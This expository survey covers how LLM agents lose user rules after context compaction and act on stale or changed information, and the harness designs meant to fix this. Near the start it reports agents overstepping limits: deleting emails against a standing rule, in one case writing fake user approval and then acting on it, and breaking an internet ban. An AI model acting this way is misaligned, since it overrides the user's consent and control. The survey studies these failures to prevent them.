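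The harness first has to recognise which sentences are standing rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each message from the user and add any new rule to the list. The model captured 90% to 95% of the rules in their three kinds of session. It did worst on rules about actions, the kind that matters most for an inbox, and missed about 12% of them. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%, adding the list raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

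Repeating the rule was much less effective in the recreated inbox, where the agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The researchers had repeated the rule only once, straight after compaction, and the agent could then work through up to 100,000 tokens of context. The *Governance Decay* tests were much easier because the forbidden request came soon after the rule.

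Repeating the rule at regular intervals might help. Gamage recommends doing this every 7 to 10 turns, depending on the model. The paper's abstract presents this as a way to restore compliance, but none of Gamage's experiments tested it.

A list of rules also has to be updated when the user changes them. The version Wang and colleagues describe adds rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. If a user first asks the agent to confirm every deletion and later exempts newsletters, the list may contain both instructions, and the agent could follow the older one. The agent could also make the opposite mistake and ignore a rule that still applies. "Don't act until I tell you to" depends on whether the user has given permission, so the harness has to preserve that fact as carefully as the rule itself. Even with these protections, hostile content in the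 context can cause an agent to lose or disregard a rule.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

All of these methods depend on the model following the text it receives. A harness can instead make the forbidden action impossible. In the recreated inbox, the deletion tool ran as soon as the agent called it. If it had waited for the user to press a button, a lost instruction would have led to an unexpected approval request while every email was still in place. Reversible actions also give some protection, and the tool in this experiment moved emails to the trash instead of erasing them.

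Compaction doesn't affect such a check, because the rule is in the software rather than the context. In the ProgramBench runs, Salle and colleagues counted 26 violations after a summary, all of them of the ban on internet access. Blocking the network would have prevented them.

Enforcement has drawbacks. A user who has to approve hundreds of deletions may start approving them without looking. The check must cover every way of getting the same result, since an agent that can't use the deletion tool might delete the same data with a general command. Somebody also has to set up the restriction in advance, which is hard for a rule that a user types halfway through a session.

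Many instructions are also too vague for a program to check. A harness can stop an agent from changing a certain folder, emailing an outside address or spending more than $100, but it can't easily check whether an implementation is original or whether the agent is working as carefully as the user asked. Instructions about how to work were among those that summaries dropped most often in the SWE-chat sessions. The only way to protect most of them is to keep their wording in the model's context.

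## Observations that no longer match the world

A tool result records what a file or web page contained at one moment, and the source can change afterwards. Keeping the result word for word in the context therefore doesn't keep it up to date. It does protect a rule, because a rule holds until the user changes it.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains the code of an online shop. Orders get free shipping if their total reaches a threshold set in a configuration file. The agent reads the file, where the threshold is 100. An edit that the agent doesn't see then lowers it to 50. When the agent has to say whether an order of 60 qualifies, it answers no. The answer is wrong, even though the agent recalled what it had read and reasoned from it correctly.

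### A definition of staleness

Let $\text{read}_j(R)$ be what reading the source $R$ at step $j$ would return. If the agent reads the source at step $i$, its observation is $o_i = \text{read}_i(R)$. With $C_j$ as the context at step $j$, Liu, Fang and Qian define staleness as

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

In the shop example, $o_i$ contains 100 and $\text{read}_j(R)$ would contain 50. The agent may never do that second reading, so its context doesn't always show whether an observation is stale. An old-value error, by contrast, can occur only when the context contains a later value that the agent could have used.

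The definition is broad enough to also cover file contents that the agent itself has since edited. One new line in a log makes an earlier reading stale, even if the agent needed only the first line. Liu, Fang and Qian therefore define failure separately: the agent treats a stale observation as current and produces an output that conflicts with a fresh reading.

The definition leaves out anything the agent wrote based on an observation. A note such as "orders under 100 pay for shipping" is just as wrong after the change as the observation it came from.

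### Changing a file after the agent has read it

Liu, Fang and Qian measured how often agents fail in this way using 40 tasks built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered sentences needed for the answer, for example by changing a year or a name. As soon as the agent had read an altered sentence, a program restored the original in the file, but the agent's context still contained the false version. If the agent tried to answer before all the sentences had been restored, the program restored the rest first.

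The agent could search and read files but had no command line. The researchers compared four ways of handling the change and ran the tasks without alterations as well. The table shows the share of correct answers and the tokens used over all 40 tasks.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50%, 590,000 | 37.5%, 409,000 | 60%, 563,000 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 65%, 610,000 | 57.5%, 431,000 | 77.5%, 621,000 |
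| Required comparison of old and new text | 90%, 1,079,000 | 77.5%, 663,000 | 95%, 903,000 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 100%, 503,000 | 100%, 390,000 | 100%, 525,000 |
| No alterations | 100%, 285,000 | 100%, 220,000 | 100%, 411,000 |

Automatic repair, the researchers' own system, used 46% fewer tokens in total than the required comparison, but 28% to 77% more than runs without alterations. With DeepSeek, it produced 40 correct answers against 38 for the comparison method, a difference that could be due to chance because there were only 40 tasks. Its lead over giving no notice was large for every model.

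The scores without a notice may be too high. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, so a model might remember the true fact from training and ignore the altered sentence. It couldn't recall the contents of a private configuration file this way.

### Agents with and without a warning

Without a notice, nothing in the context showed that the file had changed. GLM typically read the altered sentence, formed an answer and repeated it after the program had restored the file.

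With the alert, the agent did have a warning, and it still often failed. The traces for GLM show what it did next:

| After the alert | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent read a file again | 17 of 18 |
| It didn't, although the alert was already visible | 2 of 8 |
| It didn't, and the alert came only when it tried to answer | 4 of 14 |

GLM gave 16 of its 17 wrong answers in runs where it didn't reread the file. The alert named the file but not its new contents, so the agent could correct its answer only by rereading the file or by guessing. The agent chose when to reread, and it may have done so more often on easier tasks. But the restored file contained the evidence for the right answer, so rereading probably accounts for most of the difference.

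The required comparison removed this choice because the agent couldn't submit an answer until it had called a tool that displayed the removed and restored sentences together. GLM still got nine of the 40 tasks wrong. By then the correct sentence was in its context, so some of these mistakes may be old-value errors. The comparison also added tool calls because the agent had to repeat it after each further restoration. GLM called the tool at least twice in 21 tasks.

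### Tracing an observation to its source

Liu, Fang and Qian's repair system, Concord, is based on an idea from computer hardware. A processor keeps copies of data in a fast cache and has to update or discard a copy when the original changes. Concord treats each observation in the context as such a copy.

When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version, the part of the source it covers and its position in the context. For files, the version is a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. Concord indexes the links between sources and observations in both directions, so it can start from a changed file and find every observation that depends on it, including those of other agents.

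A monitor then has to detect the change. In the tested version, Concord checks the hash whenever an agent edits a file with a particular patching tool. If the hash has changed, Concord looks up the affected observations and compares the edited part of the file with the part that the agent read, so an edit to line 200 doesn't invalidate an observation of lines 1 to 50.

If the two parts overlap, Concord can update the observation with the new text, mark it as outdated, leave it out of later prompts or make the agent read the source again. The tested version based its choice on the size of the change. It replaced the text if the length stayed the same and at most a fifth of the tokens differed (or at most two tokens, for very short passages). It also replaced the text if the old and new versions had a similarity score of at least 0.78. For larger changes, it removed the observation and made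 the agent read the source again. In the shop example, replacing 100 with 50 is a small change, so the next call would contain 50.

This doesn't change the agent's own text. If the agent has already written that an order of 60 doesn't qualify, that sentence stays in the context alongside a threshold of 50, and nothing explains the contradiction. Liu, Fang and Qian acknowledge that Concord doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions based on stale observations.

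Their benchmark hardly tests this weakness. The program restored each sentence immediately after the agent had read it, so Concord could often repair the context before the model had processed the false version. The perfect scores show that the tracking worked on these tasks, but they are little evidence of how well it would work for an agent that has spent 50 steps building on the old value.

Replacing text in the middle of the context also breaks the cached prefix, so everything after the edit has to be processed again. The token totals don't include this extra computation. Adding a correction at the end would preserve the cache but leave the old value in the context.

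### Sources that send no change signal

Concord can repair an observation only if something detects the change. The tested version monitors only the patching tool, so it would miss an edit that a person made in an ordinary text editor. A broader version could use the operating system's file notifications to catch such edits. For a remote database or website, the harness may have to check the current version at intervals, and it could miss a rapid series of updates. Some results combine several sources, which makes it harder to determine what a change affects.

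Where no signal is available, a harness can refresh its data on a schedule. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this with an agent that answered questions about a simulated company's software licences. The harness kept copies of the company's data outside the context, refreshing user and licence assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. The simulation recorded every change, so the researchers could separate outdated answers, which had been right when the harness copied the data, from answers that had never been right. The table counts the outdated answers across 180 questions.

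| | Copies first made 1 day earlier | Copies first made 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

All four remaining errors at 28 days involved prices. Contract terms were 29 days old by then but caused no errors, because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. On average, a value that changes once a year will change about 0.08 times between monthly refreshes, while one that changes weekly will change about 0.14 times between daily refreshes. The second is riskier even though it is refreshed more often.

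The study used one model and synthetic data. With scheduled refresh at 28 days, 59 of the agent's 63 wrong answers had causes other than outdated copies.

### Old and new evidence left side by side

Sometimes the agent receives evidence that implies, without stating, that an earlier fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios about a user's life. In one, the user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark concerns assistants that remember a user across conversations, not agents working on one task. But the plain models received the earlier conversations in their context window, so their results are also relevant to short-term memory.

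In half of the scenarios, the later remark concerns the same fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the rest, it concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as with the broken leg. Each scenario has three questions, and the table gives the share that two models answered correctly.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, different fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, different fact |
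|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model, with 55.2% overall. It usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but when a question assumed the old fact was still true, it tended to answer as if it were. An agent would face the same problem if a user asked it to write a notice about "our free shipping over 100" after the threshold had changed.

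Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but they might be on holiday. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may score higher.

Systems with a separate memory store mostly did badly too. LightMem, the best existing one, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but got 56% of those wrong. The problem began at storage, when LightMem often found the old entry but marked only 3.3% of the old entries it found for an update, so both versions stayed in the store. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides whether each old entry still holds when new evidence arrives. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% and LightMem 17.8%. CUPMem did much better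 on questions that presupposed the old fact (75% to 78%) than on open requests for advice (32% to 43%).

### Several agents in one workspace

Observations become outdated faster when several agents work on the same material. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts to draft the reservation. Another agent then changes the date to 21 June, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June.

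Khan used GPT-4o to run six scenarios modelled on published templates for multi-agent systems. In 90 of the 100 sessions with a shared, editable workspace, an agent read something that another write later contradicted. This happened in none of the 500 sessions without such a workspace. Khan concedes that the contrast follows largely from the definition, and many of the 90 cases may be harmless. In one, the task description changed only from "Plan and execute" a piece of work to "Continue executing" it.

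A common precaution in programming is to give each agent its own copy of the files, known as a worktree, and merge the copies at the end. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls this the safest default for simultaneous changes. It prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes while they work, but as soon as one agent edits a file, the others have an outdated version of it.

In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared worktrees with a shared workspace called STORM. STORM records the version of every file an agent reads and rejects the agent's edit if any of those files has since changed, even if the edited file hasn't. It then gives the agent the current text and a list of what changed so the agent can try again. The table shows the average share of tests passed on Commit0-Lite, in which agents fill in the missing code of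 16 software projects.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Separate worktrees | 63.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 70.5% | 63.2% |

STORM beat worktrees with all three models, but a single agent did slightly better than STORM with two of them. STORM's advantage over worktrees was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another. Dividing the work carefully didn't stop tasks from overlapping. By an approximate measure, 21.7% of first-round tasks shared files with another task when four agents could work at once, and 35.1% did with eight.

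Automatically merging simultaneous edits doesn't solve the problem either. Merging software can preserve every character from both agents and still produce a program that doesn't compile, because the edits rest on incompatible assumptions (Cho and Lee, 2026, *AgentRoom*). Cho and Lee had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger, and a model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs that shared a workspace averaged 0.575, compared with 0.544 for one agent. When the agents could also reserve files and message each other, the average was 0.669. Pairs with separate copies averaged only 0.456, but the merging rule was crude and kept only the later version of any file both agents had written.

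STORM's rule can reject edits that would have been fine. If an agent has read 20 files and each has a 5% chance of having changed, the chance that at least one has changed is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Most of those changes may not matter to the edit. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead notifies the affected agent and lets it judge whether the change matters.

In the main example, a faulty update has left several services on a live server cluster running a bad version. One of two agents has to find and repair those services. The other has to create a trial copy of one service, matching the version that service is running.

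| Time | Event | Service | Trial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists the faulty services | Bad version | – |
| 4.5 s | The second agent reads the service's version | Bad version | – |
| 6.1 s | The second agent creates the trial copy | Bad version | Bad version |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent repairs the services on its list | Good version | Bad version |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was on the bad version and ready to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. Assigning each agent separate things to change wouldn't have helped, because they were already changing different things. The second agent relied on a reading that the first then made stale.

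With CoAgent, the second agent received a notice of the service's new version and corrected the copy with a single command. If notices went in both directions, agents could keep making corrections forever. For example, if one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$ and the other has to set $y$ to half of $x$, each correction requires another. CoAgent therefore ranks the agents at the start and sends such notices in one direction only.

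The researchers tested ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With notices, the success rate came within 5% of the rate for running the agents one after the other, and the work took about 30% less time. Locking anything an agent had read saved almost no time, because the agents often waited for each other. Restarting an agent after a conflict was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 83% more tokens.

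The agents misjudged a notice in five of the 100 trials, far less often than agents failed after an alert in the experiment with altered files. CoAgent's notices include the new value, whereas those alerts gave only a file name, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks and models also differed. Lyu and colleagues tested only conflicts between two agents whose changes all passed through CoAgent. A person who changed the cluster directly would not trigger a notice.

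## When to look again, and changes between looking and acting

If nothing notifies an agent that a source has changed, the agent or its harness has to decide when to read the source again. Rereading everything before every action would be slow, but an agent that never rereads may act on outdated information. Even if the agent has just read a source, the source can change while the agent chooses an action and carries it out.

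### A rule for looking again

Suppose an agent read a price some time ago and is about to buy at that price. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of price changes per hour and $\Delta t$ the hours since the agent looked. Looking again costs $c$, and acting on a price that has changed costs $L$. If changes occur at a constant rate and independently of one another, the chance of at least one change is $1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$. The agent should look again when the expected loss is greater than the cost of looking:

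$$L\left(1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t}\right) > c.$$

If $L$ is greater than $c$, this happens once

$$\Delta t > -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right).$$

For a price that changes once an hour on average, the rule gives these times:

| Loss from acting on a changed price | Look again after about |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cost of looking | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2 times | 42 minutes |
| 20 times | 3 minutes |
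| 200 times | 18 seconds |

If the loss is no greater than the cost of looking, the agent should never look again. When the loss is much greater, the waiting time is roughly $c/(\lambda L)$, so doubling either the loss or the rate of change halves it.

These numbers are illustrative, and the rule makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows the rate of change, that every change causes the same loss, and that a fresh look always leads to the right action. Real prices, however, often change in bursts or at fixed times. The rule also treats any change as harmful, although some values change back. If a lock flips between two positions at rate $\lambda$, the chance that it differs from the last reading is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-2\lambda \Delta t})$, which never exceeds one half. Looking again would therefore never be worthwhile with $L = 2c$, but with $L = 20c$ it would still become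 worthwhile after about three minutes.

The rule also assumes that the agent acts as soon as it has looked. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, drop this assumption by dividing the age of the information into the time before the decision, $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$, and the time between decision and action, $\Delta_{\text{act}}$. The chance that the fact still holds at the moment of action is

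$$e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{fresh}}} \times e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}.$$

Looking again just before deciding raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second, so it reduces the expected loss by only $L e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}(1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{fresh}}})$. If the purchase goes through two hours after the decision, the agent with $L = 20c$ should look again only if its reading is more than 28 minutes old, and the agent with $L = 2c$ shouldn't look again at all. Both would do better to look shortly before the purchase goes through, if they can still cancel it then.

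When an action depends on several facts that change independently, their rates of change add up. A travel plan that relies on ten facts, each of which changes once a day on average, has a 34% chance that at least one changes within an hour.

A harness can apply a rule like this without calling the model. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) recommends ordinary code for simple cases, such as refreshing data after a set time. But somebody has to set that time in advance for each kind of information, as Singh and colleagues did for their simulated company's licences. The model has to decide when to refresh everything else.

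### Looking again after a pause

A model can't judge the age of an observation unless the harness includes times in the context. Otherwise, two messages look the same whether a minute or a week passed between them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models look again when people think they should.

The TicToc dataset has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, ranging from archival records to stock markets. At the end of each conversation, the agent can answer the user's question from an earlier tool result or call the tool again. For example, a user who has booked a flight may ask later whether the booking still stands. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. The length of these pauses depends on the subject, so a long pause is much shorter in share trading than in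 an archive.

At least five people judged each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions in which the judges clearly preferred one choice. They scored each model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always called the tool, or never did, would score 50%.

None of the 18 models did well. The best scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called the tool more often when they had timestamps, but in both kinds of case. The timestamps apparently made them generally more cautious without helping them judge which information was likely to have changed. Stating the length of the pause outright helped little, so calculating it wasn't the main difficulty.

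Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns as a rough measure of elapsed time. This would mislead an agent that makes 20 tool calls in a minute, or one whose user replies the next morning.

Written reasoning made little difference in the Qwen3 models, probably because they rarely reasoned about time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

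Further training worked much better. The researchers trained several open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, to prefer the choices people had made. Scores rose sharply on scenarios left out of training, although these had the same format as the training scenarios.

TicToc measures agreement with people, who may check too often or too seldom. But removing the unclear cases should have made the test easier, so the low scores are still a bad sign. Siavoshian and colleagues found that even a model with 3 billion parameters can learn to use elapsed time. After training with the time in its prompt, it chose the right action in 98.9% of test cases. That task was easier because the prompt stated how long data stayed valid or how long a job would run, whereas in TicToc the model has to estimate how fast things change.

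TicToc tested no models from 2026. The more recent *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) examined 940 responses to users who returned after a break. The agents reliably checked a simulated clock when the prompt left out the date, but they still often described past appointments as upcoming. An agent can therefore look up the time and fail to apply it to what it read earlier.

### When the world moves while the agent thinks

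In most agent tests, nothing changes until the agent acts, so it can take any amount of time to think. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built at Meta that simulates a phone with 12 apps, and its clock keeps running while the model generates text. The harness adds notifications to the context just before each call to the model, so if something happens while the model is thinking, the model sees it only at the next step.

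One group of tasks tests whether the agent takes the right actions within set time windows. For example, it has to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The table shows how GPT-5 did at three levels of reasoning effort, both on these tasks and on ones that require a long series of actions without such time limits.

| Reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Timed tasks |
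|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Extra reasoning more than doubled the success rate on long series of actions but lowered it on timed tasks. With the clock stopped while the model was thinking, the success rate on timed tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high effort, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is faster. GPT-5 was therefore better at working out what to do but took too long to act.

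Slow thinking explains only part of the failures, since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the timed tasks with the clock stopped. Some tasks also require several actions almost at once, and the harness allowed only one tool call at a time.

Froger and colleagues recommend that agents think briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for hard ones. How long an agent should think also depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose a model makes the right decision 70% of the time after 5 seconds of thought and 95% of the time after 60 seconds, but any change while it is thinking makes the decision wrong. If changes occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and $q$ is the accuracy after $T$ seconds of thought, the chance of success is $q e^{-\lambda T}$.

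| Average time between changes | 5 seconds of thought | 60 seconds of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 93% |
| 3 minutes | 68% | 68% |
| 1 minute | 64% | 35% |

The accuracies are invented, but they show why the best amount of reasoning depends on the task. Fresh reasoning helped greatly in the file-lock experiment, and it caused no harmful delay because events waited for the agent's turn. But an agent bidding in an auction might lose more from the delay than it gains from the reasoning.

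An agent can plan around such delays only if it knows how long its own work takes. *AgentTime* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made large errors predicting their own running time. A harness can measure the delay and include it in the context, but only after the step ends.

The models in Gaia2 date from 2025 or earlier. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in a simulated home whose conditions keep changing while the agent works. Fifteen tasks had timing requirements, such as running a device for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Claude Opus 5, in the Claude Code harness, met every timing requirement in 10 of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both in Codex, each did so in 8.

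These results are much better than the Gaia2 scores, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the models. In many of the failures, the agent had scheduled the right kind of action, but the device was not in the required state when the time came. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses, and in one of them, Hermes, agents sometimes didn't schedule the later action.

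### A page that changes before the click

The check-to-act gap is the time between the observation an action is based on and the moment the action takes effect. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. A browser agent observes the page and decides to click on an article. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads on top of the article. The agent clicks on the planned spot and opens the advertisement.

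A person would probably notice the advertisement and stop. The agent gets no new picture of the page between deciding and clicking, and its model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds per step. Security researchers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use".

The researchers built nine web pages and ran ten open-source browser agents on them and on five real websites. On the pages they built, they timed a change to occur after the agent had observed the page.

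| What changes | Example | 7 agents that click on screen positions | 3 agents that select page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link | All failed | None failed |
| A value | A ticket limited to $600 rises from $500 to $700 | All failed | All failed |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | All failed | All failed |

An agent that selects a page element rather than a screen position can still click on a link that has moved. If the link has disappeared, the action fails, and the agent doesn't click on something else. How the agent acts matters more than what it can see. An agent named Midscene received the page's structure but clicked on positions, and it failed the layout tests. Selecting the right element doesn't help when a price changes, because the "buy" button is still the same element.

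These results show what agents do when a page changes between looking and acting, but not how often this happens on ordinary websites. The tests with expiring passwords mostly measure speed. If a password expires faster than the model can respond, even an agent that notices the expiry can't log in with it. Someone who controls a page can also time such changes deliberately, so keeping the gap between looking and acting short helps security as well as reliability.

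### Checks and actions in separate tool calls

The gap can also extend over several steps. An agent may read a calendar in one call, reason about the result, then book a meeting in a later call. If someone else takes the slot in between, the agent double-books it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined how common this pattern is in tasks from an existing benchmark covering banking, Slack messages, travel and office work.

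In a review of 66 tasks that require at least two tool calls, 56 included a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. This shows that agents very often depend on earlier readings, but it isn't a failure rate, because a task was counted if a change could have caused an error, whether or not anything changed.

The researchers then tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. Automatic detection of risky pairs of calls caught 25% of the exposed cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The detector used only the tools' descriptions, so it had no information about what the user wanted. Combining a check and an action into one tool shortened the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

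With all three remedies in place, the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 exposed plans, which are 83% of the total. It may count only the flaws that the automatic detector found, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the exposed runs. The shorter gap is a clearer result than the drop in flaws.

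### Checking just before acting

An agent can narrow the gap between looking and acting by looking again just before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added such a check to one of the ten browser agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model chooses an action, two standard browser functions record changes to the page's content and to the size of its elements. Just before the click, a program inspects these records and, if it finds any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

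The agent made the error in all 14 test cases without the check, and never made it in ten runs of each case with the check. Warning the agent in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising, because however carefully the model had reasoned earlier, it had no new information when the agent clicked.

The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step. It cut the time between the agent's last look at the page and its click from around 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. On a page that changes once a minute on average, this reduces the chance of a change during that time from 15% to 0.2%.

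Cancelling an action prevents an error but doesn't complete the task, and the researchers counted only errors. An agent whose password has expired still has to request a new one and enter it in time. The check also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a new advertisement at the edge of the page. If a page changes every ten seconds on average and the model needs ten seconds to plan, the program would cancel 63% of the actions. Monitoring only the button would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss a new price elsewhere on the page.

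### Joining the check and the action

A joined tool checks and acts in ordinary code, without calling the model in between. For example, an agent can call one tool that pays a bill if the balance is high enough, rather than reading the balance, thinking and then paying. This removes the model's thinking time, which is the longest part of the gap between the check and the action.

When one tool both checks and acts, the model has to give its conditions in advance, because it can't interpret the result of the check before the tool acts. Code can compare a balance with a bill, but it can't easily determine whether the latest emails mean that a meeting is still wanted. Developers also have to build a tool for each combination of check and action they expect.

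Lilienthal and Hong describe their joined tools as "atomic", which would mean that nothing else can happen between the check and the action. But the remaining gap of 0.07 seconds suggests that the two still run one after the other. If another program empties the account during that gap, the payment goes ahead based on an outdated balance.

### Conditional writes

To close this last gap, the service that stores the data has to do the check itself as part of the change. This is called a conditional write, and many databases offer it. Suppose an agent reads a ticket record with the price $500 and the version number 17. It then sends the instruction "buy if the record is still at version 17". If the price has changed, the record has a new version number and the service rejects the purchase. The service treats the comparison and the purchase as one operation, so no other change can come between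 them. STORM, the shared workspace for coding agents, similarly rejects an edit if a file the agent read has since changed.

Web browsers have no equivalent for clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose one. The agent would send each click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. They also suggest that the browser could briefly freeze part of a page while the agent acts. Either method would need support from browser makers.

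A conditional write protects only against changes that its condition covers and the service can check. A hotel's booking system can confirm that the room price is unchanged, but it can't check whether the airline has just cancelled the guest's flight. An agent that books both can still end up with a hotel room but no flight.

After a refusal, the agent must also read and think again, which is a problem for slow agents. If a record changes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, an agent that takes $T$ seconds per attempt and is refused after any change needs $e^{\lambda T}$ attempts on average. For a record that changes once a minute, that is 1.2 attempts if the agent takes ten seconds and 20 if it takes three minutes. It is often better for the condition to state what the user wants, such as "buy if the price is at most $600", so that the purchase goes through despite changes that don't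 matter to the user.

If a service doesn't support conditional writes, the agent can inspect the result after acting, as it would to detect a command that failed silently. This helps only if the agent can still undo the action.

### Decisions carried out hours later

A last-second check can come too late when the agent has to commit earlier. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for a dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces a power cut from 19:50 at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. A more careful search at 13:05 would not have helped, because the company hadn't announced the cut yet. The assistant has to receive the announcement while there is still time to change the plan.

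The researchers built a system that records each of an agent's decisions, the facts behind it and the deadline for changing it. When news arrives, the system searches these records for decisions that the news might affect. The researchers tested the system with short, invented notices. In one test, 64 of 128 decisions had to change because of later news.

When no news reached the models, they got exactly half of the decisions right. This follows from the design, since the system keeps every decision that receives no news, although the researchers present it as confirmation of their theory. A more useful finding is that the models changed their decision at least 90% of the time when the crucial notice reached them. The main difficulty was getting the notice to them, because it might name the substation but not the restaurant.

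| What the search used | Crucial notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its stated reasons | 62% | 17 of 96 |
| All background facts on record as well | 100% | 89 of 96 |
| A list of events to watch for as well | 92% | 20 of 96 |

The misleading notices concerned things that appeared in a decision's background facts but did not affect the user's plans. A model wrote the list of events when it made the decision, while its context still contained the reasons for it. The list matched most of the crucial notices and few irrelevant ones.

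The models differed greatly in how well they judged the timing of a notice. In 16 cases, a disruption was over before the user's activity began, so the plan could stand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the plan in all 16, while Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B always dropped it. GPT-6.1 Sol got all 75 decisions right in another test, even when it received all the news published in the meantime, most of which was irrelevant.

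Receiving too much news may do little harm to a strong model, although sending everything used three to four times as many tokens. A weaker model needs a more selective search, or a program that compares the dates for it. Either way, a search based on recorded facts can miss a dependency that nobody recorded when the agent made the decision.
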